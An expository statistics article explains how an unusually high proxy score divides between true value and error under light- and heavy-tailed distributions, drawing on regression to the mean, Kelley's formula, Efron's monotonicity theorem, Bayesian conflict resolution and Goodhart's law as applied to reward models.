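# How a large proxy score splits between true value and error when their tails differ

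## The question: how much of a high score is real?

A proxy score is a number that people use in place of something they care about but cannot observe. Exam marks stand in for knowledge, and a trial result stands in for the effect of a treatment. AI developers use reward models, which score the outputs of other AI systems, in place of human judgment. No proxy is exact, so when a score is unusually high, part of the excess usually comes from the true value and part from error. Anyone who acts on the score needs an idea of the proportions. These depend heavily on the tails of the two probability distributions, that is, on how quickly very large true values and very large errors become improbable.

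Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines the director of a research program that runs 2,000 trials of health interventions. The trials are unbiased, so repeating one many times would average out to the intervention's true quality, but any single result is noisy. One intervention has a measured performance of 4. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the director's best guess of its true quality is only 2, but other distributions give very different answers.

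### True value plus error

Write V for the true value, X for the error and U for the proxy score, so that

U = V + X.

The equation alone assumes nothing, because X is defined as U minus V. The assumption is that V and X are independent, so knowing an item's true value doesn't help predict the error in its score. Thomas and Kwa (2023) make this assumption in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, but also say that real life violates it. For example, more ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate. Independence simplifies the problem because the split then depends only on the separate distributions of V and X. We can also safely let V and X both average zero, so that a score of t is the same as an excess of t (the score's distance above its average).

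We may know a high score exactly, or know only that it clears a cutoff. The director who reads a single trial result learns that U = t, and wants the distribution of V among interventions that would have scored exactly t. A funder who promotes every intervention that clears a cutoff t learns only that U ≥ t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the cutoff as a simple model of optimization, and suggests that it could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The model is crude because real training procedures have biases that a cutoff leaves out.

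The expected true value for scores at or above a cutoff t is the average of the expected true values at each exact score s ≥ t, weighted by how common each score is. If scores are normally distributed, nearly all the weight is just above the cutoff. For example, fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. If the probability of exceeding t instead falls as 1/t², 64% of the values above 4 also exceed 5, and many scores are far above the cutoff.

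### A contest between explanations

Let f_V and f_X be the densities of value and error, which give the relative likelihood of values near each point. Independence makes the density of any pair (v, x) the product f_V(v) f_X(x). A score of exactly t rules out every pair except those with x = t − v. Rescaling what remains so that it totals one gives

f(v | U = t) = f_V(v) f_X(t − v) / ∫ f_V(w) f_X(t − w) dw.

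The denominator is the density of the score at t. It is the same for every v, so only the numerator affects how the score splits between true value and error. Each v is one explanation of the score, in which the true value was v and the error was t − v. We compare two explanations by dividing one product by the other. An explanation is the less likely of the two if either its true value or its error is too improbable, even if the other part is ordinary.

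With a cutoff, the error only has to be at least t − v, so the probability P(X ≥ t − v) replaces the factor f_X(t − v), as in the appendix to Kwa and colleagues' paper. This probability never falls as v rises, so a cutoff either reweights the distribution of V towards higher values or leaves it unchanged. If V and X are independent, selection above a cutoff cannot bring the expected true value below its average without selection, but it can fail to raise it by a useful amount.

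### Kinds of tail

The tail function of a variable Z is P(Z > t) as a function of t. A variable is light-tailed if its tail function falls at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that P(Z > t) ≤ C e^(−at) for some positive constants a and C. It is heavy-tailed if its tail function falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) P(Z > t) grows without limit for every positive a, however small. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, use the equivalent test that the average of e^(aZ) is infinite for every positive a.

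Many theorems need a heavy tail that is also regular. A non-negative variable Z is subexponential if, for two independent copies Z₁ and Z₂, the ratio P(Z₁ + Z₂ > t) / P(Z > t) tends to 2 as t grows. The reason for the 2 becomes clear once one breaks up the numerator, as Foss and Richards do:

P(Z₁ + Z₂ > t) = P(Z₁ > t) + P(Z₂ > t) − P(both exceed t) + P(neither exceeds t, but the sum does).

The chance that both exceed t is the square of a small number and hardly matters. A limit of 2 therefore requires the last piece to be negligible too. Two middling values almost never combine to pass a high threshold; one value passes it nearly alone, a pattern that probabilists call the single big jump. Heavy-tailed distributions that fail this test exist, but none is in common use. (Work on concentration inequalities uses the word "subexponential" for nearly the opposite, a tail that falls at least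 as fast as an exponential.)

The tail function describes how rare large values are. To compare explanations for a high score, it also helps to know how much less likely a slightly larger value is, which the log-density slope measures. At a point z, the slope equals −f′(z)/f(z), the rate at which the logarithm of the density f falls as z increases. Where the slope is 2, increasing z by a small δ multiplies the density by about e^(−2δ).

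| Distribution | Kind of tail | Log-density slope at z | At z = 5 | At z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Light | z | 5 | 10 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Light, at the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal (e raised to a standard normal) | Heavy, subexponential | (1 + ln z)/z | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Pareto with P(Z > z) = 1/z² | Heavy, subexponential | 3/z | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each one-unit increase in a normal variable divides its probability density by a larger factor than the one before, while for a Pareto variable, a common model of wealth, the factor shrinks. A distribution is log-concave if the slope of its negative log density never decreases, as is true of the normal and the exponential.

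For a fixed score t, attributing slightly more to value and less to error makes the value term less likely, at a rate set by V's slope at v, and the error term more likely, at a rate set by X's slope at t − v. Where the two slopes are equal, a small shift in either direction leaves the likelihood of the split unchanged to first order. If both slopes rise further into the tails, this balance point is the most likely split. If both fall, it is a low point between two peaks, and the likelihood is concentrated near the ends, where one term supplies almost all of the score. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) shows this at the midpoint for two non-negative terms with the same distribution. For large sums, the density of one term's share peaks at one half if the slope keeps rising and dips there if it keeps falling.

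### A score of 10

As a toy example, suppose that value V and error X can each be only 0, 5 or 10. Each is 0 with probability close to one and 5 with probability 1 in 100. A score of 10 can come from 5 + 5, from value alone, or from error alone. The probability of 5 + 5 is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

The even split has probability 1 in 10,000. If an excess of 10 has probability 1 in a million, the two one-sided splits together have probability 2 in a million, so the even split is 50 times likelier. If an excess of 10 has probability 1 in 1,000, the one-sided splits together have probability 2 in 1,000 and are 20 times likelier than the even split. All three splits are equally likely when an excess of 10 has probability 1 in 10,000.

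In every case, the first five units of excess reduce the probability by a factor of 100. The next five reduce it by a further factor of 10,000 when an excess of 10 has probability 1 in 1,000,000, by 100 at the tie, and by only 10 when an excess of 10 has probability 1 in 1,000. One term is more likely to supply the whole excess than to split it equally with the other only if the second five units reduce the probability by a smaller factor than the first five.

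The same arithmetic applies to continuous densities. Let both terms have a density proportional to exp(−z^a) for positive z. An even split of a score of 10 has likelihood exp(−2 × 5^a), while a split with everything on one side has likelihood exp(−10^a). With a = 2, the even split is more likely by a factor of e^50. With a = 1, the exponential distribution, the two are equally likely. With a = 1/2, the one-sided split is more likely by a factor of about 3.7, and this factor grows with the score. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, plots a similar example with two Weibull variables (a family whose tails can be light or heavy) that have mean 1 and sum to 10. Given that sum, the density of one term peaks in the middle for light tails, is flat for exponential tails, and peaks near 0 and near 10 for heavy tails.

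Wierman also gives a thought experiment in which fifty students have a combined height of about 300 feet and a combined 1,025,000 Instagram followers. The height total suggests that many of them are a little over six feet tall, perhaps because the basketball teams are in the class. The follower total suggests that one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern a "conspiracy" and the second a "catastrophe".

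People disagree about which pattern to expect in practice. The economist Scott Sumner has argued that extreme events, such as Bob Beamon's record long jump of 1968, generally have multiple causes. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, replies that this holds only when the influences are light-tailed. If outcomes have a heavy tail, at least some of the influences must too, and a single large cause becomes the better guess. To Cunningham, Beamon's jump looks like an outlier with a single large cause. Beamon had a following wind and thin air, but so did rivals who jumped much less far. The general argument is stronger than this example, because one jump is little evidence about the shape of a tail.

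### When only the error has the slower tail

So far value and error have had the same distribution. Suppose instead that an excess of 10 has probability 1 in a million for value but 1 in 1,000 for error, while an excess of 5 still has probability 1 in 100 for both. Error alone then produces a score of 10 with probability 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the even split and 1 in a million for value alone. Error alone is therefore the most likely of the three explanations, 10 times as likely as the even split and 1,000 times as likely as value alone.

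| Who has the slower tail | 5 + 5 | Value alone | Error alone | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (10 is 1 in a million for both) | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5 |
| Neither (10 is 1 in 10,000 for both) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5 |
| Both (10 is 1 in 1,000 for both) | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 5 |
| Error only | 9.1% | 0.1% | 90.8% | 0.46 |

The last row implies that a higher score can come with a lower expected true value. A score of 5 can come from value alone or from error alone, each with probability 1 in 100, so the expected true value at that score is 2.5. At a score of 10, it is 0.46.

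Cunningham gives everyday examples of this reversal. A low price is attractive until it is so low that it becomes suspicious. A website experiment that shows an improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but one that shows 50%, give or take 1%, probably has a faulty set-up. Sampling noise in such experiments is close to normal, and real effects may well have a heavier tail than that noise. But implementation mistakes also cause errors, and Cunningham considers the tail of those errors heavier still.

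Uncertainty about the size of the noise can have the same effect. In a later version of Neyman's example, the director no longer knows how noisy each trial was and models the standard deviation of the noise as lognormal. The error averaged over that uncertainty has a heavy tail, even though the noise in each trial is normal. Expected quality peaks at 0.57 when performance is about 2.8 and declines at higher performance, so no result could convince the director that an intervention belongs in the top quarter.

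### Three measures of the split

"How much of the score is real?" can mean at least three things. It can ask for the expected gain in V, which is the average true value given the score minus the overall average. It can ask for the share of V, which is the fraction of the excess that comes from true value. It can also ask for the probability that V is the large term, meaning that most of the excess came from true value.

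In the toy example, whenever value and error have the same distribution, symmetry makes the expected gain 5 and value's average share of the score one half. But as the tails get heavier, the chance that value supplied the whole 10 rises from 1% to almost 48%. An average share of one half can therefore mean that value reliably supplies about half the score, or that it has roughly equal chances of supplying all of it or none.

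The likeliest true value can also grow without limit as the score rises, while its share of the score shrinks towards zero. Suppose the error is standard normal and the true value v has a much lighter tail, with density proportional to exp(−v⁴). At a score of t, the likeliest v satisfies 4v³ = t − v, where the slopes of the two log-densities balance. At a score of 34 the likeliest true value is 2, about 6% of the score; at a score of 260 it is 4, about 1.5%.

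A high score can have a large expected gain even when it is probably all error. Suppose a score of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of being all value and is otherwise all error. The expected gain is 100, which may be enough for someone who can repeat the selection many times, but someone who chooses once has a 99 in 100 chance of gaining nothing.

Kwa and colleagues study the expected gain. They use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where ever stronger selection on the proxy leaves expected true value no higher than no selection would. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Lehtomaa instead studies the share given an exact sum. Subexponentiality concerns the probability that a particular term is large. Given that two independent copies sum to more than t, the chance that the first exceeds t tends to one half as t grows.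 Lehtomaa points out that this limit puts no detailed requirements on how the two terms divide a sum of exactly t.

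## Two light tails share the excess

### Regression to the mean

When value and error both follow normal distributions, value supplies the same fraction of the excess on average at every score. The idea goes back to Francis Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, which compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Whether the parents were tall or short, their children's heights differed from the average by only about two-thirds as much as the mid-parent height did. Statisticians now call this regression to the mean.

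Galton compared regression toward the mean to pouring a fixed proportion of water into wine, which weakens every wine by the same fraction. He attributed the dilution to remote ancestors, whose heights average out to the population average. The result holds even without that theory, because a couple's height is an imperfect proxy for the height they pass on.

Galton also found that the fraction depends on the direction of the prediction. A man's mid-parent deviated from the average by only one-third as much as he did, although inverting the two-thirds would suggest one and a half times as much. Ordinary parents are so numerous that an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. Similarly, on an unbiased test, people with a true value of v score v on average, but people who score well above average have, on average, a true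 value below their score, because many of them are more ordinary people with a lucky error.

### The share in the normal case

The educational psychologist Truman Kelley applied this to mental tests in the 1920s. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, wanted counselors to see how much error the scores contained. Mislevy (1993), in *Some Formulas for Use with Bayesian Ability Estimates*, traces the standard correction to Kelley's textbook of 1923:

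estimated true value = R × score + (1 − R) × average score, where R = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

Here σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of value and error, and R is the test's reliability, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true value.

To derive the formula, let V and X be independent normal variables with mean zero. For a score of t, the likelihood of a true value v is proportional to

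exp(−v²/2σ_V²) × exp(−(t − v)²/2σ_X²).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so V is still normally distributed once we know the score. Its mean is at the peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

v/σ_V² = (t − v)/σ_X², which gives E[V | U = t] = t σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²) = Rt.

The coefficient of −v²/2 in the exponent is 1/σ_V² + 1/σ_X². For a normal distribution this coefficient is one over the variance, so the variance of V given the score is σ_V²σ_X² / (σ_V² + σ_X²), which equals (1 − R)σ_V² and doesn't depend on t.

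Suppose exam scores average 100, true knowledge has a standard deviation of 12, and error has a standard deviation of 6. Then R = 144/180 = 0.8. If a student scores 130, we expect 24 of the 30 excess points to be real, so the best guess of the student's true value is 124. The standard deviation around that guess is 5.4, and the chance that the true value is 130 or more is about 13%. For a score of 160, the best guess is 148 and the standard deviation is still 5.4. That is 9% of the excess, compared with 18% for a score of 130, so the higher the score, the more reliably true value makes up close to 80% of the excess.

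The same share applies to selection above a cutoff, because the formula is linear. Students who score at least 130 have an average score of 134.7 and an average true value of 127.7.

Kelley's estimates are closer to the truth on average than raw scores are, with a typical error of 5.4 in the example instead of 6. But they are biased for any person who is not average, as Brennan (2012) explains in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. If a student whose true value is 124 took the exam many times, the raw scores would average 124, but the corrected scores would average only 119.2.

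The estimate also depends on which group's average one uses, so the same person can have several estimates. If two schools have averages of 110 and 90 and the same spread as before, a score of 130 implies a true value of 126 at the first school and 122 at the second. Mislevy accepts using group averages to make the best bet about a person, but considers it unfair to use them to award benefits, because two people with the same score would get different results. For proxies in general, an excess has meaning only relative to the population the item came from.

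As Mislevy points out, a set of best guesses can also misrepresent the population. In the exam example, about 1.3% of scores exceed 130, but only 0.6% of true values do. Correcting every score lowers the share above 130 too far, to 0.3%. The corrected scores are too tightly bunched because each one leaves out the remaining uncertainty about that person's true value.

### Equal slopes

The condition that gave the normal split, v/σ_V² = (t − v)/σ_X², equates the log-density slopes of value and error. This is the balance point described earlier, where one more unit lowers the likelihood equally whether it comes from value or error. When both slopes rise, this is the most likely split, whatever the exact shapes of the densities.

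In *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*, Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017) turn this into a method for approximating the probability of a large sum. The main theorem, which they credit to Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1993), covers densities whose slopes rise smoothly enough and without limit. The method finds the two values that add up to the sum and where the densities have equal slopes, then approximates the probability from the region around that pair.

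The rule makes it easy to see what happens when the tails are light but not normal. Let the densities of value and error be proportional to exp(−(v/a)^p) and exp(−(x/b)^p) for positive v and x, with the same exponent p above 1. The scales a and b set how far each distribution stretches. The slopes are p v^(p−1)/a^p and p x^(p−1)/b^p. Setting them equal gives

(v/x)^(p−1) = (a/b)^p, and therefore v/x = (a/b)^(p/(p−1)).

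This ratio doesn't depend on the score, so value's most likely share of the excess is the same at every high score. For p = 2 the ratio is (a/b)², which is the ratio of the variances, as in Kelley's formula. Because a/b is squared, if value has twice the standard deviation of error, it supplies four-fifths of the excess rather than two-thirds.

For other exponents, the share of the term with the larger scale is as follows.

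| Exponent p | Scale twice as large | Scale 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| 2 (normal) | 80.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.5 | 88.9% | 57.1% |
| 1.2 | 98.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.1 | 99.95% | 74.0% |
| 1.01 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

As p falls to 1, p/(p−1) grows without limit, so even a slightly larger scale eventually gives one term almost the whole excess. This happens because each term's slope becomes nearly constant. With p = 1.1, a value ten times as far out has a slope only 26% higher, so the term with the larger scale must supply a very large part of the score before its slope matches the other's. At p = 1, the exponential case, the slopes are constant, and there is no balance point unless the scales are equal.

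If the scales are equal, the most likely split is even for every p above 1. Lehtomaa proves that for two non-negative terms that share a distribution of this kind, each term's share converges to one half as the sum grows. The spread around the even split is proportional to t^(1−p/2). For p between 1 and 2, the spread grows more slowly than the score, so the shares still converge to one half.

### When one light tail is lighter than the other

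Fixed shares depend on the two exponents being equal. In the earlier example with a standard normal error and a value density proportional to exp(−v⁴), where the slopes balance at 4v³ = t − v, value's share shrinks towards zero. At high scores v is tiny compared with t, so 4v³ ≈ t and

v ≈ (t/4)^(1/3).

To double the true value, one therefore needs roughly eight times the score.

At a score of 1, however, the likeliest split is exactly even, so ordinary scores are a poor guide to extreme ones here. This proxy's reliability R is 0.25, so Kelley's formula would attribute a quarter of the excess to value at every score. At a score of 260, the formula would give a true value of about 66, but the likeliest true value is 4. A straight line fitted to ordinary scores would overstate the true value of the best items by a factor of 16, even though both tails are light.

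If we exchange the two distributions, most of a large score comes from the true value. With a normal true value and an error density proportional to exp(−x⁴), the most likely explanation of a score of 260 is a true value of 256 and an error of 4. Selecting for higher scores then makes the error a smaller fraction of the score. The variable with the heavier of the two light tails accounts for nearly all of the excess, so the proxy's accuracy at high scores depends on whether that variable is the true value or the error.

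Asmussen and colleagues show that, in general, the smaller part grows in proportion to t^((p−1)/(q−1)), where q is the exponent of the lighter tail, p is the exponent of the heavier one, and q > p > 1. For exponents 4 and 2 the power is 1/3, as above. The smaller part's share also shrinks when the exponents are closer together. If the true value is standard normal and the error density is proportional to exp(−x^1.5), the power is 1/2, and the likeliest true value is about 14 at a score of 100 but only about 149 at a score of 10,000.

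Yet the likeliest true value grows without limit as the score rises. In the example with exp(−v⁴), moving from a true value of 2 to 3 divides the value density by e^65, because 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65. It also reduces the error from t − 2 to t − 3, which multiplies the normal density of the error by e^(t−2.5). At scores above 67.5, the second factor is larger, so 3 is the likelier true value. For any pair of true values, moving to the higher one divides the value density by a fixed factor and multiplies the error density by a factor that grows with the score, so the higher value is likelier once the score is high enough.

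This argument requires only that the error's slope rises without limit and that higher true values are possible. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states the corresponding result for expected value, which grows without limit when the error's tail is lighter than exponential. The growth may be too slow to be very useful. With the cube root above, a true value of 8 would require a score of about 2,056, far more than a normal error could plausibly produce.

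### Why expected value rises with the score

In the toy example where only the error had a slower tail, the expected true value fell as the score rose. Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that this cannot happen when value and error are independent and both log-concave. Saumard and Wellner (2017) restate the theorem and give a new proof in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*. They also note that only the error has to be log-concave for value to rise with the score.

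The reason is visible in the odds between two possible true values, a lower one v₁ and a higher one v₂. Given a score of t, the odds in favor of v₂ are

[f_V(v₂) / f_V(v₁)] × [f_X(t − v₂) / f_X(t − v₁)].

Only the second ratio depends on the score. If t rises slightly, both errors grow by the same amount and become less likely. The logarithms of f_X(t − v₁) and f_X(t − v₂) fall at rates given by the error's slope at t − v₁ and t − v₂ respectively. The lower true value v₁ requires the larger error. If the error is log-concave, its slope is at least as high there, so f_X(t − v₁) falls at least as fast in proportion, and the odds move towards v₂ or stay the same. This is true for every pair, so the whole distribution of V and its average shift upwards or stay where they are.

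If the error is log-concave, expected true value never falls as the score rises, even if true value has a heavy tail, because the argument doesn't depend on the shape of the value distribution. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that expected error never falls if true value is log-concave. If both are log-concave, each extra point of score adds between zero and one point of expected true value, because neither expectation can fall and the two must add up to the score.

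The conclusion extends to anything that rises with true value. Saumard and Wellner's review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) describes how Hwang and Stefanski (1994) applied Efron's theorem to measurement error. If a patient's average response rises with the true dose, it also rises with the measured dose, provided that the error is log-concave and independent of both the true dose and the response. Efron's theorem also covers more than two terms. The review proves this by induction, using the fact that a sum of independent log-concave variables is log-concave. A proxy with several independent sources of error can therefore be handled the same way if each source is log-concave.

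Efron's theorem does not establish how fast expected true value rises with the proxy score, or guarantee that it keeps rising. An exponential error is log-concave, but its log density has a constant slope, which allows expected true value to level off. The theorem also requires independence. If value and error are both normal but have a strong enough negative correlation, expected true value can fall as the score rises.

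### An inefficient proxy that still works

The normal case has served as an argument against pessimism about proxies. Drake Thomas, who co-wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, at first took Goodhart's law to mean that strong enough optimization of an imperfect proxy fails to deliver the goal. Thomas then met the objection that if the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, every extra unit of the proxy brings the same expected amount of the goal, however far one goes. Optimizing the proxy is then inefficient but still delivers the goal.

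On a graph of true value against proxy score, lines of equal likelihood form tilted ellipses. If value and error have equal variances, the expected true value rises by 0.5 units for each unit of score, however high the score. That slope is shallower than the long axis of the ellipses, which rises by 0.62 units of value per unit of score.

We can measure the inefficiency by comparing selection on the score with selection on true value. When a quantity is normally distributed, the top fraction of items averages k standard deviations above the mean, where k depends only on the fraction. Selecting on true value therefore raises the average true value by kσ_V. Selecting on the score raises the average score by kσ_U, where σ_U is the standard deviation of the score, and raises the average true value by R times as much. Since σ_U = σ_V/√R, the gain in true value is √R × kσ_V. Selecting on the score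 achieves 89% of the possible gain in the exam example and 71% when the variances are equal. These percentages are the same whether we keep the top tenth or the top millionth.

Thomas later found this story "a little too rosy". It covers only errors that are independent of the goal, and a proxy can fail in other ways. Even for independent errors, the reassuring answer depends on normal distributions having thin tails. The post therefore warns against using normal distributions by default in toy models, because their tails are lighter than those of most real quantities.

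Galton expected height to be normally distributed because it is the sum of more than a hundred bones, cartilages and other parts. Sums of many small independent contributions tend to look normal. The same reasoning may apply to an exam with many short questions, but it is most reliable near the middle of a distribution. Rare, large errors, such as marking mistakes, may hardly affect ordinary scores and still account for many of the extreme ones.

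### The vanishing correlation among top scorers

Even with normal tails, strong selection weakens the correlation between a proxy and the goal among the selected items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this correlation among items that score in the top fraction α. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, and strong when it becomes negative. For a normal goal and an independent normal error, they prove that it approaches zero, but "extremely slowly".

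We can see why from the split already derived. The true value of an item equals R times its score plus a random remainder, and the remainder has the same spread at every score. Strong selection leaves only items with similar scores, because most of them are just above the cutoff. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the mean, and z is large, the remaining scores have a standard deviation of about σ_U/z. Differences in score then explain less and less of the differences in true value. Dividing the part of the spread that the score explains by the part that it doesn't explain gives a correlation of approximately

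1/(εz), where ε = σ_X/σ_V.

For normal scores, z grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 ln(1/α). El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem includes the smaller corrections, and gives a correlation of approximately

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

With equal variances for value and error, exact calculation gives these results, with true value in units of its own standard deviation.

| Fraction kept | Correlation of score and true value among those kept | Average true value | Average if one could select on true value |
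|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top millionth | 0.19 | 3.50 | 4.95 |
| Top billionth | 0.15 | 4.35 | 6.16 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes as selection first begins to tighten. Keeping only the top tenth nearly halves the correlation, while going from the top millionth to the top billionth lowers it only from 0.19 to 0.15. The average true value keeps rising throughout, so a low correlation among finalists is poor evidence that the selection has failed. However, the exact order of the finalists' scores is a weak guide to who is best, and a further, independent measurement would be more informative than small differences in the first.

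El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the correlation remains satisfactory as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For the exam, where ε is 0.5, this means keeping at least the top 14% of students. Within that group the correlation is about 0.65, down from 0.89 among all students. If the spread of the error were only a quarter of the spread in true value, the same rule would allow keeping as few as the top 0.03%.

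## A heavy-tailed term takes nearly all of the excess: results from 1961 to 2013

Value and error share the excess in an extreme score only if both have light tails. If one has a heavy tail and the other's tail is sufficiently lighter, the heavy-tailed term supplies nearly all of the score, and the lighter term stays near its usual size. Bayesian statisticians reached this rule by studying what to conclude from an observation that contradicts their expectations, and probabilists reached it by studying how often a sum of random quantities, such as a year's insurance claims, becomes very large.

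### Observations that contradict expectations

A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, and uses an observation to revise it into a posterior. In the simplest case, the observation equals the unknown quantity plus an independent error. The proxy problem is this case, with V as the unknown quantity, the score U as the observation, and the distribution of V given U = t as the posterior.

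If value and error are both standard normal, the best guess for a score of 10 is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 less than once in three million draws, so both would be extraordinary. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on conflicts between a prior and an observation. They consider a compromise unrealistic when it contradicts both, and report that heavy-tailed models typically produce estimates that follow one of the two.

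Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti with first noticing this behavior in 1961, when he considered a single observation of an unknown mean. They credit Dennis Lindley with describing it in 1968 and recommending heavy-tailed distributions as protection against outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid proved sufficient conditions on the prior and the error for an outlier to lose all its influence as it moves further away. Exchanging the roles of the prior and the error gives conditions under which a statistician should give up the prior and accept the observation. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan proposed conditions that are easier to check and extended the analysis to outliers within a larger sample.

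### A normal term and a Cauchy term

The usual example pairs a normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). The Cauchy density is bell-shaped near zero, but the probability that a draw exceeds t falls only as 1/(πt) for large t, so about 3% of draws exceed 10.

Suppose that true value is standard normal and error is standard Cauchy. Given a score of t, the density of V is proportional to

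e^(−v²/2) × 1/(1 + (t − v)²).

The normal factor keeps v within a few units of zero. Over that range, if t is large,

1/(1 + (t − v)²) ≈ (1/t²)(1 + 2v/t).

The factor 1/t² is the same for every v and cancels. The expected true value is therefore close to the average of v(1 + 2v/t) over the original normal distribution. Since V averages 0 and V² averages 1,

E[V | U = t] ≈ 2/t.

The expected true value falls towards zero as the score rises, because the far tail of the Cauchy density is nearly flat. At a score of 100, a true value of 2 requires an error of 98 and a true value of −2 requires an error of 102. The Cauchy density is only 8% higher at 98 than at 102, so the score is only weak evidence that the true value is 2 rather than −2. With a normal error, the density at 98 would be e^400 times the density at 102.

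If true value is Cauchy and error is normal, the same calculation gives an expected error of about 2/t, and so

E[V | U = t] ≈ t − 2/t.

Exact calculation gives these expected true values:

| Score | Both normal | Normal value, Cauchy error | Cauchy value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
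| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 | 99.98 |

At a score of 1 the three models nearly agree. With a Cauchy error, expected true value peaks at about 0.75 and then declines. Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, describe this as the usual pattern. An observation's influence grows with its distance from the other information up to a threshold, then gradually declines to zero.

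The blog post *Bayesian surprise*, prompted partly by election polling in New Zealand, explains the intuition without algebra. It compares two models of a surprising poll result. The result should change a forecaster's mind if the truth can be far from what the forecaster expected but polls cannot land far from the truth. In the other model, where polls can miss badly but the truth must be close to what the forecaster expected, the result should not change the forecaster's mind.

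### How heavy the tail must be

The equal-slopes condition, which determined how two light tails share an excess, also shows why the true value stays small here. A standard normal true value v has slope v, and a Cauchy error x has slope 2x/(1 + x²), which never exceeds 1. The slopes can therefore be equal only when the true value is 1 or less, however high the score.

Student's t distributions extend this result to milder tails. Their degrees of freedom, ν, equal 1 for the Cauchy distribution and grow without limit as the distribution approaches the normal. For large x, the density falls as 1/x^(ν+1). The slope of the negative log density is (ν + 1)x/(ν + x²), which peaks at (ν + 1)/(2√ν) when x = √ν. The likeliest true value cannot exceed this peak.

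| Degrees of freedom of the error | Highest that the likeliest true value gets | Score at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cauchy) | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.05 | 15.1 |

All four errors are heavy-tailed, and for each the most likely true value eventually returns to zero as the score rises. But with 100 degrees of freedom, the decline starts only at a score of about 15, and scores that high are too rare to matter in practice. So knowing that an error is heavy-tailed is not enough to tell whether observed scores are in the range where its tail dominates.

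Statisticians also use t distributions to protect against outliers in more complicated models. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, generated 20 points around a straight line and moved the last point steadily upwards. A regression that assumed normal errors tilted towards the outlier, while regressions that assumed t-distributed errors did not follow it. As Gagnon points out, this protection makes the estimates less efficient when there are no outliers. The loss can be large for a proxy. Someone who assumes a Cauchy error when the error is normal would estimate the true value behind a score of 5 as 0.44 instead of 2.5, and might pass over the best item.

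### Credence

In 1990 O'Hagan called c the "credence" of a density that falls as 1/x^c, so a Cauchy density has credence 2 and a t density with ν degrees of freedom has credence ν + 1. Andrade and O'Hagan extend the idea by giving light-tailed distributions infinite credence. When the prior and an observation are far enough apart, the one with the lower credence loses its influence.

The variances of sources of information determine how much weight each one gets when they roughly agree, but the weight depends on their tails when they conflict. A proxy can therefore be extremely accurate for ordinary items and still be mostly wrong about the ones with the highest scores. For example, suppose true value is standard normal and the error is a standard Cauchy variable divided by 100, so that half of all errors are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. A score of 3 then has roughly a nine in ten chance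 of being almost entirely real. A score of 5 has only about a 1 in 100 chance, because a normal value near 5 is much rarer than an error that large, even from this narrow Cauchy distribution.

Several observations that agree are harder to dismiss than one because, as Andrade and O'Hagan explain, their credences add up. If true value has a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, its credence is 5. One extreme measurement with a Cauchy error has credence 2, and two that agree have 4, so the prior still outweighs them. Three that agree have 6, and in the limit they outweigh the prior. The credences add up only if the errors are independent, since repeating a measurement with the same fault adds nothing.

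Desgagné and Angers give the example of a portfolio manager who combines a prior belief about the next day's return on a stock index with the predictions of ten experts. If all eleven sources have the same kind of tail, the manager's posterior can be unaffected by up to five of them, even if all five are wrong in the same direction.

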